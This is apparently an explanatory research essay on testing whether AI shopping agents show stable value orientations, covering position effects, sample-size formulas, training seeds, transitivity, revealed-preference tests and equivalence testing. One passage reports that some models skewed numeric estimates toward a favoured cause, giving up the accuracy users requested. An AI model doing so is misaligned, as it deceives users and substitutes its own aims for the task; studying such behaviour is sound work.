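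Opus seems to have been guessing what an ordinary shopper would want. In a related test with sunscreen, it ruled out tinted, powder or stick products in 17 of its 100 explanations, although the request mentioned none of these. Stated reasons are weak evidence, but here they match a difference in what the models bought. The author could have tested the explanation by moving the 447,221 reviews to another bottle and checking whether Haiku and Sonnet then chose that one.

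All six lists stayed in the catalogue's order, so a model's preference for a product could not be separated from a preference for its position. A separate test on eight skincare searches presented each list in its original order and in reverse, ten times each per model. When the catalogue's top product moved from first to last, Haiku chose it 11 times out of 80, down from 28, and Sonnet chose it 11 times, down from 15. In the mineral sunscreen search, all three models almost stopped choosing the top product after it moved. No model mentioned position in its reasons.

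A trade publication ran this small test through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which may add its own instructions. The test shows that models from one company can respond differently to the same list, but six searches are too few to estimate how often they do.

Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, surveyed frontier models across 161 product categories and found 28 in which every model had the same dominant first choice. The September tracker left 100 categories out of its agreement test, for reasons such as missing answers or ties for first place, so 28 out of 161 probably understates how often the models agree.

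Some differences matched the models' makers, with Anthropic's models tending to recommend Claude Code and OpenAI's tending to recommend Codex. But the leading product in some categories differed between two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra. The answers cited web sources, so the models may have read different material, which makes the survey's differences harder to attribute to priors than differences found with a fixed list.

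### What 48 out of 50 shows

In the coffee search, Opus picked a medium roast 48 times out of 50, or 96 per cent. The simplest 95 per cent interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives 91 to 101 per cent. A choice share can't exceed 100 per cent, so a better method is the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of runs and *z* is 1.96. For 48 out of 50, the interval is 87 to 99 per cent, which is enough to say that Opus strongly favours this coffee on this list.

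Ten runs give a much less precise estimate. If a model picks a product 5 times out of 10, the confidence interval runs from 24 to 76 per cent. The reversed-list test ran each model only ten times on each order of a list. That is enough to establish a fall from ten picks to none, but not a fall from six to four.

Comparing two versions of a page, or two models, takes more runs than describing one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each arm needs about

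n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 50 and 60 per cent, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 runs per arm is sensible. Telling 50 from 70 per cent takes about 90 runs per arm, and telling 50 from 55 per cent takes about 1,560.

### Why more runs can't replace more pages

These formulas treat every run as a fresh piece of evidence, which is right for a claim about one page. A claim such as "this model buys the cheapest option half the time" covers many pages, and runs on the same page share whatever is peculiar to it. With *P* pages and *R* runs on each, the variance of the estimated average is

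σ²_page / P + σ²_run / (P × R)

More runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the model buys the cheapest product 50 per cent of the time on average, but the share varies between pages with a standard deviation of 30 points. The page variance is then 0.09, and the run variance within a page averages 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. An experimenter with a budget of 1,000 runs could spend them in several ways:

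| Pages | Runs per page | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 30.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6 points |
| 50 | 20 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points |

One run on each of 1,000 pages gives the best estimate of the average, but it can't show whether the model is consistent on any single page. A few runs on each of many pages is usually a good compromise. The same reasoning applies to prompt wordings, since a thousand runs of one wording don't measure how the model responds to another.

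In the Shopify test, the three models did not all share a favourite on any of the six searches. But if they would share one on 39 per cent of all such searches, a set of six would still include no such case about 5 per cent of the time. Raising the number of runs from 50 to 5,000 would barely reduce the uncertainty about how often the models agree, because there would still be only six searches.

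Testing both models on the same pages helps. If a page makes its cheapest product equally attractive to both, that effect cancels out of the difference between them. Some pages will still affect one model more than the other, and only testing on more pages will average out this interaction.

### Similar values, different products

Models that buy different products may still have similar values. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, on tasks that set two values against each other. The benchmark contains 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated environments. Psychologists checked each task's scoring guide and two example solutions, one favouring each value. A language model used the guide to score how far the agent's actions served each value.

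Within a task, the value with the higher score wins. The researchers estimated each value's strength from these results using the Bradley–Terry formula, the conditional logit for two options.

The 14 models had broadly similar rankings. Care or loyalty came first among the moral values for 11 of them, and conscientiousness was among the top three personality traits for 12. Privacy was in the bottom two of the everyday-life values for all 14.

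Dong and colleagues also point out that the models' average scores fell within narrow bands. For the moral values, the highest average was about 6 per cent above the lowest. This is weaker evidence than the rankings, because an agent that pursues one of two conflicting values will tend to score low on the other, and agents with opposite priorities can therefore have the same average. If one agent scored 8 for care and 4 for authority, and another the reverse, both would average 6.

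The models' rankings may also agree partly because every model faced the same tasks. If protecting privacy took more steps than the alternative, or the judge was stricter about it, all 14 models would rank it low regardless of their priors.

Even if the models' values are similar, small differences in emphasis could produce the pattern in the Shopify test. For example, two models might both give quality more weight than low price, the first by 70 to 30 and the second by 55 to 45. If coffee X scores 8 for quality and 4 for cheapness, and coffee Y scores 6 and 7, the first model would favor X (6.8 to 6.3) and the second would favor Y (6.45 to 6.2).

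| | Coffee X | Coffee Y |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.70 × 8 + 0.30 × 4 = 6.80 | 0.70 × 6 + 0.30 × 7 = 6.30 |
| Second model | 0.55 × 8 + 0.45 × 4 = 6.20 | 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 7 = 6.45 |

The first model prefers X and the second prefers Y, although both give quality the most weight. If the models choose consistently enough that their conditional logit scores are ten times these totals, the first buys X in 99 per cent of runs and the second buys Y in 92 per cent. Because an agent buys only one product, a slight difference in weights can produce an almost complete difference in purchases.

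Models can also follow different rules to serve the same value. Choosing the bottle with the most reviews and choosing the most ordinary bottle are both ways to avoid a purchase the user will regret. A benchmark that scored both as caution would show no difference between Haiku and Opus. Few of the conflicts in *Agent-ValueBench* are relevant to choosing between two backpacks, so models could all rank loyalty above authority and still choose different ones.

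Conversely, if every model recommends the same payment service, one may do so because it is cheap and another because it is well known.

Dong and colleagues ran the agents in four different surrounding programs and found that changing the program shifted the value profiles in ways that did not simply add to each model's own tendencies. A value profile therefore describes a model in a particular program, and a comparison of models should hold the program fixed. GPT-5.4 also showed different priorities when answering multiple-choice questions than when acting on matching tasks.

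### Decoding seeds and training seeds

A decoding seed changes the answer that a finished model gives. A training seed sets the network's random starting values and often the order of the training examples, so two training runs with the same data and code but different seeds produce different models.

Fifty repeats of an experiment on Opus 5 test only one trained model. The results can show that this model favours medium-roast coffee, but not that Anthropic's training methods lead to that preference. A second training run with the same methods might have produced a model that picked dark roast just as reliably. Outsiders can't check this, because developers usually release only one finished model from each set of training methods.

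Open models make the test possible in principle. Researchers have released some sets of models that differ only in their training seed, though mostly models too small to operate a shop. With five larger copies, an experimenter could give each the same milk pages and compare how often it bought carton A. These are two invented results:

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Copy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
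| Result 1 | 91% | 88% | 90% | 93% | 89% |
| Result 2 | 95% | 22% | 70% | 8% | 61% |

In the first case, the training recipe reliably produces the preference for A. In the second, each copy may have a stable preference of its own, but the recipe does not determine what that preference is. Repeated runs of copy 1 alone would look much the same in both cases.

The distinction between separately trained copies of a model and repeated purchases by one copy matters most for claims about causes. Suppose a researcher adds praise for low prices to the training data, and the average share for the cheapest carton rises from 50 to 70 per cent. The researcher trains five copies with the added text and five without, and copies of the same kind differ with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95 per cent interval for the effect then runs from about −9 to 49 points. A million purchases by each copy would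 not narrow it much, because the uncertainty comes from having only ten models.

Repeating only the later stages of training would cost much less. Parikh found that recommended brands narrowed the gap with the best-known ones during preference optimisation, although the training examples hardly mentioned them. A researcher could start from one open model and repeat that stage with several random seeds. If the same brands gained every time, the cause would probably be the training examples or the starting model. If different brands gained each time, the brand a model chose most often would depend partly on chance during training, even if the model chose it consistently afterwards.

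## Testing whether choices are consistent with one another

A model that buys the same carton of milk in 95 of 100 runs on one shopping page is consistent on that page. Its choices on different pages may still contradict one another, and repeating one page would not reveal this. If the model applies a stable standard, such as low price, its choices between different pairs of products should fit into a single ranking.

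### Three cartons in a circle

Choices are transitive if an agent that takes A over B, and B over C, also takes A over C. Suppose a shop sells these three cartons:

| Carton | Rating | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 stars | $5 |
| B | 4.5 stars | $4 |
| C | 4.4 stars | $3 |

An agent that follows the threshold rule described earlier treats ratings less than 0.2 stars apart as equal and chooses by price. It picks B over A and C over B because the ratings in each pair are that close and its pick is cheaper. But A is rated 0.2 stars higher than C, so it picks A over C, and its choices form a cycle.

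A shop with a 10-cent exchange fee could exploit this with what economists call a money pump. An agent buys A for $5, swaps it for B and gets 90 cents back, then swaps B for C and gets another 90 cents. It then pays $2.10 to swap C for A. The user has the original carton again but is 30 cents poorer, and the shop can repeat the cycle.

A real shop could more easily exploit the cycle by choosing which products to show together. It can sell this agent any of the three cartons by showing it next to the one it beats, whereas a transitive agent would never buy its least preferred carton from a page of two.

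### Two baskets and a budget

Shoppers also buy several things at once, in quantities that depend on prices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends the idea of consistency to baskets. If an agent buys one basket when it could have afforded another, it reveals a preference for the one it bought. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the formal condition. If basket x_t is revealed preferred to basket x_s, directly or through a chain of other baskets, then

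p_s · x_t ≥ p_s · x_s

where p_s stands for the prices when the agent bought x_s. In other words, the preferred basket must not have been cheaper on the day the agent bought the other one.

The agent in this example breaks the rule with two purchases:

| Week | Price of milk | Price of bread | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 milk, 4 bread | $10 | $8 |
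| 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 milk, 2 bread | $10 | $8 |

Each week the agent could have bought the other week's basket for $2 less than it spent, but did not. No single ranking of baskets in which more food is better can explain both purchases.

The cost-efficiency index measures how serious such contradictions are. To calculate it, researchers multiply every budget by a factor *e* of at most 1, work out which alternatives the agent could still have afforded, and find the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. Here the index is 0.8, because the agent could afford neither alternative with less than $8. If the week 2 alternative had cost $9, the index would be 0.9, because cutting the budgets by a tenth would remove one of the two comparisons the contradiction needs. Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when the choices break the axiom, if an alternative costs exactly as much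 as the budget. Drawing prices at random makes such ties almost impossible.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function in which more is always better would produce them. An agent whose purchases satisfy GARP has therefore behaved as if it were maximising such a function.

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of consistency in a language model's choices. GPT-3.5 divided 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. The test had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, payments now and later, payments to itself and to another person, or meat and tomatoes. The model's average consistency index was at least 0.997 in every version, while people's averages ranged from 0.963 to 0.985.

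The prompts gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues changed this to "Y points = 1 unit", GPT-3.5's average consistency scores fell to between 0.70 and 0.90, although it could afford the same baskets. Its average scores also fell, to between 0.78 and 0.91, when it chose from 11 ready-made baskets. People's scores fell too, but by less. Web agents nearly always choose from ready-made options, so the lower scores may be more relevant to them, at least for a model as old as GPT-3.5.

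### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran a broader set of tests on twelve models. Each model saw two investment portfolios, described only by their expected return and standard deviation (how widely the returns vary), and answered "A" or "B" without reasoning first. For the seven open models, the researchers read the probability of each answer directly. For most tests on the five closed models, they estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. They also showed each pair with the portfolios in the opposite order.

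They scored the answers on six indices, each running from 0 to 1:

| Index | What a consistent model does | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answers with one of the labels on offer | P(A) + P(B) |
| Reflexivity | Treats two identical portfolios alike | 1 − abs(P(A) − P(B)) / (P(A) + P(B)) |
| Monotonicity | Prefers a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1 if P(better) > P(worse), otherwise 0 |
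| Transitivity | Prefers *a* to *c* if it prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* | 1 if the third choice agrees with the first two, otherwise 0 |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio improves from worse than *b* to better than *b* | 1 if ln(P(portfolio) / P(*b*)) reaches or crosses zero, otherwise 0 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between *a* and *b* when a clearly worse portfolio joins them | 2 / (1 + exp(abs(D))), where D is the change in ln(P(*a*) / P(*b*)) |

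The conditional logit assumes the last of these properties. Every model scored 1.000 for monotonicity and continuity. The other four indices varied:

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
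| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

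Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95 for transitivity. The exception is Claude Haiku 4.5, which contradicted itself in about one triple in seven. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, but its own table shows 0.857.)

The models did much worse on reflexivity. Nine scored below 0.1, which means that one label typically received more than 95 per cent of the answers when the portfolios were identical. That does no harm in itself, since the model gets the same portfolio either way, but position also decided some choices between different portfolios. In the seven open models, position decided none of the choices when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, 14 per cent when the model had to trade return against risk, and 42 per cent when the two portfolios were about equally attractive according to the fitted preferences.

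Gemma 4's independence score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. If the model had been indifferent between two portfolios, that change would make it choose one of them 94 per cent of the time. If it already chose one 99.9 per cent of the time, it would still choose it at least 98 per cent of the time. So a seller who listed a third product that no one would want might change the model's choice between two options it rated almost equally, but could hardly reverse a strong preference.

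The independence scores don't rank the models fairly, because models with weak preferences have less preference to disturb and so tend to score higher. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, but Gemma 4's answers responded almost 40 times more strongly to the same difference between portfolios. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same preferences but different degrees of decisiveness. The independence score was 0.95 for the least decisive copy, 0.86 for the middle one and 0.50 for the most decisive.

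The models' choices fitted a simple utility formula fairly well:

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, with β ranging from 0.0031 to 0.0114. The least risk-averse model would tend to choose an 8 per cent return with a standard deviation of 30 over a 5 per cent return with a standard deviation of 10. The most risk-averse model would tend to choose the opposite, and both would be acting consistently.

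These results come from quick answers to short text menus. When the researchers asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before answering, the estimated position effect grew in all four. In one, it switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. Wadi and Ma's shopping agents, by contrast, relied less on position when they reasoned more.

### What averaging over order hides

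Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) also tested consistency, on much broader questions, in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A). A single utility score for each outcome also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

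Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the two outcomes in both orders and averaged the answers. A model that always answers "A" then appears to choose each outcome half the time. They interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick something. Their evidence is that averaging made the utility scores better at predicting other choices. But averaging would probably improve the predictions even if the model just had a habit of saying "A", because it removes much of the habit's influence.

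Averaging across the two orders can also make a real preference look weaker than it is. In the earlier example of cartons A and C, A's average share was 74 per cent, but it would have been 90 per cent without the position effect.

Buchanan and Foster avoid this by averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the percentages. In the carton example, A's odds were 81 to 1 when it came first and 1 to 1 when it came second. The logarithms are 4.4 and 0, and their average of 2.2 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. This works only if coming first raises either option's score by about the same amount. Averaging the percentages would still give the right winner here, so it is good enough for finding cycles.

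### Improving an option step by step

A utility function can fit the choices a model has already made without predicting how it will respond to a new option. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this on outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. They turned each outcome into a ladder of seven versions by strengthening or weakening one property that made it desirable. They left out outcomes that could change only in quantity, and kept 100 ladders after checking that the steps had a clear order.

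If a model prefers an outcome to some rival, and prefers an improved version to the original, it should also prefer the improved version to the rival. The researchers compared every version with 30 fixed rivals, asking each question ten times in each order. This gave seven win rates for each rival, and a curve passed if the rates never fell as the outcome improved:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time, but only 59.5 per cent of the curves passed, on average over 16 combinations of model and settings. The models could recognise an improvement, but did not always favour the improved version more when comparing it with a rival.

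| Model | Curves passing, reasoning off | Curves passing, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped five of these six models. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini with either setting. Ajayi and colleagues take the results as evidence against the claim that coherence emerges with scale.

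A single dip anywhere fails the whole curve, which exaggerates the contrast with the low cycle rate in *Utility Engineering*. If each of the six steps had an independent chance of about 8 per cent of showing a dip, 59.5 per cent of curves would pass. The dips were also mostly small, since the closest smooth trend without reversals explained about 93 per cent of the variation in win rates.

A model can also pass because its choices barely respond to the changes. If a rival always wins, all seven rates are zero and the curve passes. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but only 58.0 per cent of its curves had a statistically clear trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without one. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning responded to the improvements more often but less consistently, with a clear trend in 86.1 per cent of its curves and a pass rate of only 25.3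 per cent.

The method would work well for shopping choices. An experimenter could give carton C seven different expiry dates, from tomorrow to three weeks away, and offer each version against carton A at fixed prices. If an agent bought C with ten days left but not with two weeks left, over many runs and whichever carton was listed first, it would be hard to describe the agent as weighing freshness against cost.

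### Random choices and simple rules can pass

An agent that chooses at random between A and B, B and C, and A and C can produce eight equally likely patterns. Only two are cycles, so its choices are transitive 75 per cent of the time. When it has chosen A over B and B over C, it will choose A over C half the time, so the transitivity score expected by chance on Buchanan and Foster's index is 0.5.

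Adding products makes the test much harder to pass by luck:

| Products | Pairs | Chance that random choices contain no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% |
| 8 | 28 | 0.015% |

Chen and colleagues checked their test's power, meaning its ability to detect violations, by simulating shoppers who divided each budget at random. Of these simulated shoppers, 99.9 per cent violated GARP, so random choice is unlikely to explain GPT-3.5's high scores.

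A simple rule can pass even a powerful test. An agent that always takes the higher rating will never form a cycle among products with different ratings, because the ratings are already in order. The same is true of an agent that buys the carton with the longest name. Spending half the budget on each of two goods also satisfies GARP. These tests can rule out some heuristics, such as the one with the 0.2-star threshold, but they can't distinguish a heuristic that passes from a value orientation.

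An agent that chooses only by position can still look consistent. Suppose it always takes the first carton, and the experimenter shows the pairs as A then B, B then C, and A then C. The agent takes A, B and A, as if it ranked the cartons. If the experimenter shows the last pair as C then A, the agent takes C, and its choices form a cycle.

Passing also doesn't show what the agent prefers. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to be almost neutral about risk and another to be clearly averse to it, and the copies scored 1.000 and 0.958 on transitivity, respectively. In the original model, changing the layout of the question raised transitivity from 0.994 to 1.000 but reduced estimated risk aversion (β) from 0.0091 to 0.0002. The model therefore ranked the portfolios consistently under both layouts, but showed almost no risk aversion under the second. Andrews notes more generally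 that a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible aims.

### Where cycles come from

A failed test is just as easy to over-interpret. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, but chooses with some randomness. In the conditional logit, if the odds that it follows its ranking are 1.5 to 1 for each of these pairs, the odds that it chooses A over C are 2.25 to 1. With one run per pair, this agent forms a cycle 22 per cent of the time, almost as often as an agent choosing at random. If the odds for the first two pairs were 9 to 1, it would form one 2 per cent of the time.

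Repeating each pair solves most of this problem. With 100 runs per pair, even the less decisive agent's majority choices would almost never form a cycle. The experimenter should run each pair equally often in both orders and examine the results for each order separately before combining them.

| Cause of the cycle | Results in the two orders | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Position effect | The product in the favoured slot wins in both orders | The habit remains, but correcting for position removes the cycle |
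| Noise near indifference | Shares are close to 50 per cent in both orders | The cycle usually disappears |
| A different attribute decides each pair | The same product wins clearly in both orders | The cycle remains |

A cycle can have more than one cause at once, since position matters most when the options are close. A cycle that remains after these checks is evidence that no single ranking explains the agent's choices within those pairs. The experimenter can then look for the reason by editing the products. In the opening example, reducing A's rating from 4.6 to 4.5 stars brings the gap with C below the threshold. The agent should then switch from A to C, and the cycle should disappear.

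An agent whose choices form a cycle may still have values. An agent that cares about both quality and cost could choose this way if it ignores small differences in quality, as a busy person might. Its aims would be recognisable, but others could exploit the way it pursues them.

### From pairs to full pages

These studies used short text questions, and none of the earlier tests Andrews surveys had a web agent shopping on full pages. The high transitivity scores therefore come from models that had little to read and few cues to distract them. In 2023, Chen and colleagues named supermarket shopping as a harder setting for later work.

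A mock shop could fill the gap with little extra setup. Eight products make 28 pairs, so testing each pair 20 times in each order would take 1,120 runs. To test the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), the experimenter could give the agent a fixed grocery budget and change the prices between trips.

When an agent buys one of eight products shown on a page, the experimenter can't tell how it ranks the other seven. The experimenter can still test whether its choices are consistent by removing a product it didn't choose, or adding a ninth that is worse than all the others, and seeing whether it makes the same choice. Removing a product also moves the ones after it, so the experimenter should leave its slot blank or shuffle the page in both versions.

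Discount labels and other badges need to be controlled as carefully as position. If cartons A and B carry a discount label on every page and C never does, an agent that follows labels will rank C last, and its choices will look consistent. If the label moves from pair to pair, the same agent's choices may form a cycle. Showing each pair with the label on one carton, on the other and on neither would reveal whether the agent's ranking depends on the cartons or on the label.

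## What results would show a stable value orientation

Each of the tests so far rules out only some explanations for a purchase. An agent that passes a shuffle test may still be following a discount label, and one whose choices form a consistent ranking may be ranking brand names. To show a value orientation, an experimenter has to combine the tests so that together they rule out every rival explanation.

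### Six explanations for one carton

Suppose again that an agent told only to "buy milk" picks carton A, which is the cheapest, comes first, carries a discount label and has a famous name. The table shows how six changes would affect its choice if a single explanation fully accounted for that choice. The new price format splits the cost into a shelf price and a delivery charge, so the carton with the lowest shelf price has the highest total.

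| Explanation | Order | Label | Brand names | Price format | User description | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position rule | Follows the slot | No change | No change | No change | No change | Takes the first listing |
| Badge rule | No change | Follows the label | No change | No change | No change | Takes the labelled option |
| Brand familiarity | No change | No change | Follows the name | No change | No change | Takes the best-known company |
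| Single-attribute heuristic (lowest price tag) | No change | No change | No change | Switches to the lowest shelf price | No change | Takes the lowest headline price |
| Guess about the typical user | No change | No change | No change | No change | Follows the description | Takes what most people buy |
| Value orientation (low cost) | No change | No change | No change | No change | Follows a clear request, otherwise no change | Takes the lowest total cost |

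An agent guessing what the typical user wants might treat a bestseller badge as evidence of what people like, so a bare discount label is a cleaner test.

### What the agent would have to do

Most of the entries for a value orientation are "no change" because the agent's choice should not depend on the order of the cartons, the label or, when the cartons are equally good, the names. But an agent that picks at random would also pass all of these tests. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may show no bias between two outcomes because it doesn't prefer either. The agent must therefore also respond to changes that matter. If A's price rises above B's, an agent that favours low cost should switch to B.

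The tendency should also carry over to domains where different features express the same value. In Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study, universalism could mean choosing a local business or a longer-lasting product in the shop and a low-emission flight on the travel site. A preference for low cost might show in an agent's response to a delivery charge on milk, a baggage fee on a flight and the price of printer ink. Moving the same price tags from a milk page to a bread page would be a much weaker test. Some values are hard to test this way, and the researchers left out those with no clear counterpart on a web page.

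An agent gives up nothing by taking the cheapest of three equally good cartons, so stronger evidence would come from an agent that sacrifices something, such as a better rating or a shorter search. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) show why this matters in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They had seven models choose between outcomes such as lives saved in different countries, and rankings fitted to the models' choices predicted 94.4 per cent of those held back for checking. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which the sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the piece won.

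Judges who couldn't see the offer preferred work written for a highly ranked outcome over work for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, because a direct appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. So a ranking can be coherent without influencing how hard a model works.

In other settings, models do give something up. Betley and colleagues asked models for the most accurate estimate of quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. A second version reversed this rule. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates that favoured the good cause about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58 per cent of the time, so the models were giving up the accuracy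 they had been asked for. The reversal is worth copying because a habit of guessing high would favour the good cause in only one of the two versions.

Finally, the agent should return to its default when an instruction states no preference. If a user asks for luxury milk, the agent should buy it, and when the next user types "buy milk", it should buy the cheap carton again. An agent that remembers the first request may have good reason to repeat it for the same person, so each run should start without any memory, as Gebreegziabher and colleagues' runs did.

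### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose carton A wins 60 of 100 runs with its discount label and 52 of 100 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95 per cent interval for the label's effect runs from about −6 to 22 points, so the result does not rule out a large effect.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, almost always based on a non-significant result. *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to reworded questions, found no significant differences and took this as a sign that wording had limited impact. With few enough questions, even a large effect would have produced no significant differences.

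An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is large enough to matter, and the data must show otherwise. The experimenter first sets a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, such as 5 points in either direction. The experimenter then runs two one-sided tests, one against an effect of +5 points or more and the other against an effect of −5 points or less. If the data reject both, the two pages count as equivalent. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain that checking whether a 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin gives the same decision.

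There are four possible outcomes, shown here with invented results and a margin of 5 points:

| Runs per page | A's share with and without the label | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% and 52% | −3.5 to 19.5 | −5.7 to 21.7 | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 56% and 55% | −1.6 to 3.6 | −2.1 to 4.1 | Equivalent |
| 10,000 | 57% and 55% | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.6 to 3.4 | A real effect, but too small to matter |
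| 400 | 70% and 50% | 14.4 to 25.6 | 13.4 to 26.6 | The label matters |

*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, provides an example of a detectable but negligible effect. Four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, but by at most 4.8 points. With a margin of 10 points, the English and Korean scores counted as equivalent for all twelve models in the test.

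The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the data, because afterward it is easy to pick one that fits the result. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation, and also reported results for margins of 5 and 7.

For a web agent, the right margin depends on the claim being tested. Tomek and colleagues give the example of a drug that tires a muscle, possibly by making it more acidic. It would take a change of about 0.3 pH units to explain the fatigue, so showing that the change is below 0.1 is enough to reject that explanation. If an agent buys A in 90 per cent of runs and chance would give 33 per cent, a label that explained the choice would have to account for most of the 57-point difference. Showing that the label shifts choices by less than 10 points is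 therefore enough to reject it as the main explanation, but not to conclude that sellers gain nothing from a label.

Narrow margins require many runs. According to Lakens's figures, when shares are near 50 per cent, a 5-point margin takes about 1,700 runs per page and a 10-point margin about 430. As in tests of position, the cartons should also be close in appeal.

### Values that change with the question

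The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models answered questions about values or chose between short descriptions. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the answer scale or had the model reply with a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

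In a less direct test, the models compared 600 pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. The effect was 0.770 for long-term versus short-term orientation but 0.015 for attitudes to hierarchy, so a researcher who tested only attitudes to hierarchy might have called the models stable.

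Khan and colleagues also retested a finding from *Utility Engineering*, that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than lives in others. When the answer scale had no neutral option, the model again ranked the countries unequally. When they added one, it chose neutral for every pair of the 11 countries. The ranking may have come from slight preferences that affected the answers only because the model had to choose, but the neutral answers could equally be a response it learned in training.

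Letting models answer without choosing a side can greatly change how closely their stated values match their choices. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions with "equal preference" or "depends". When models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to zero or below because few decisive choices remained. Adding an "any of these" button to the milk page would help show whether an agent's default choice reflects indifference.

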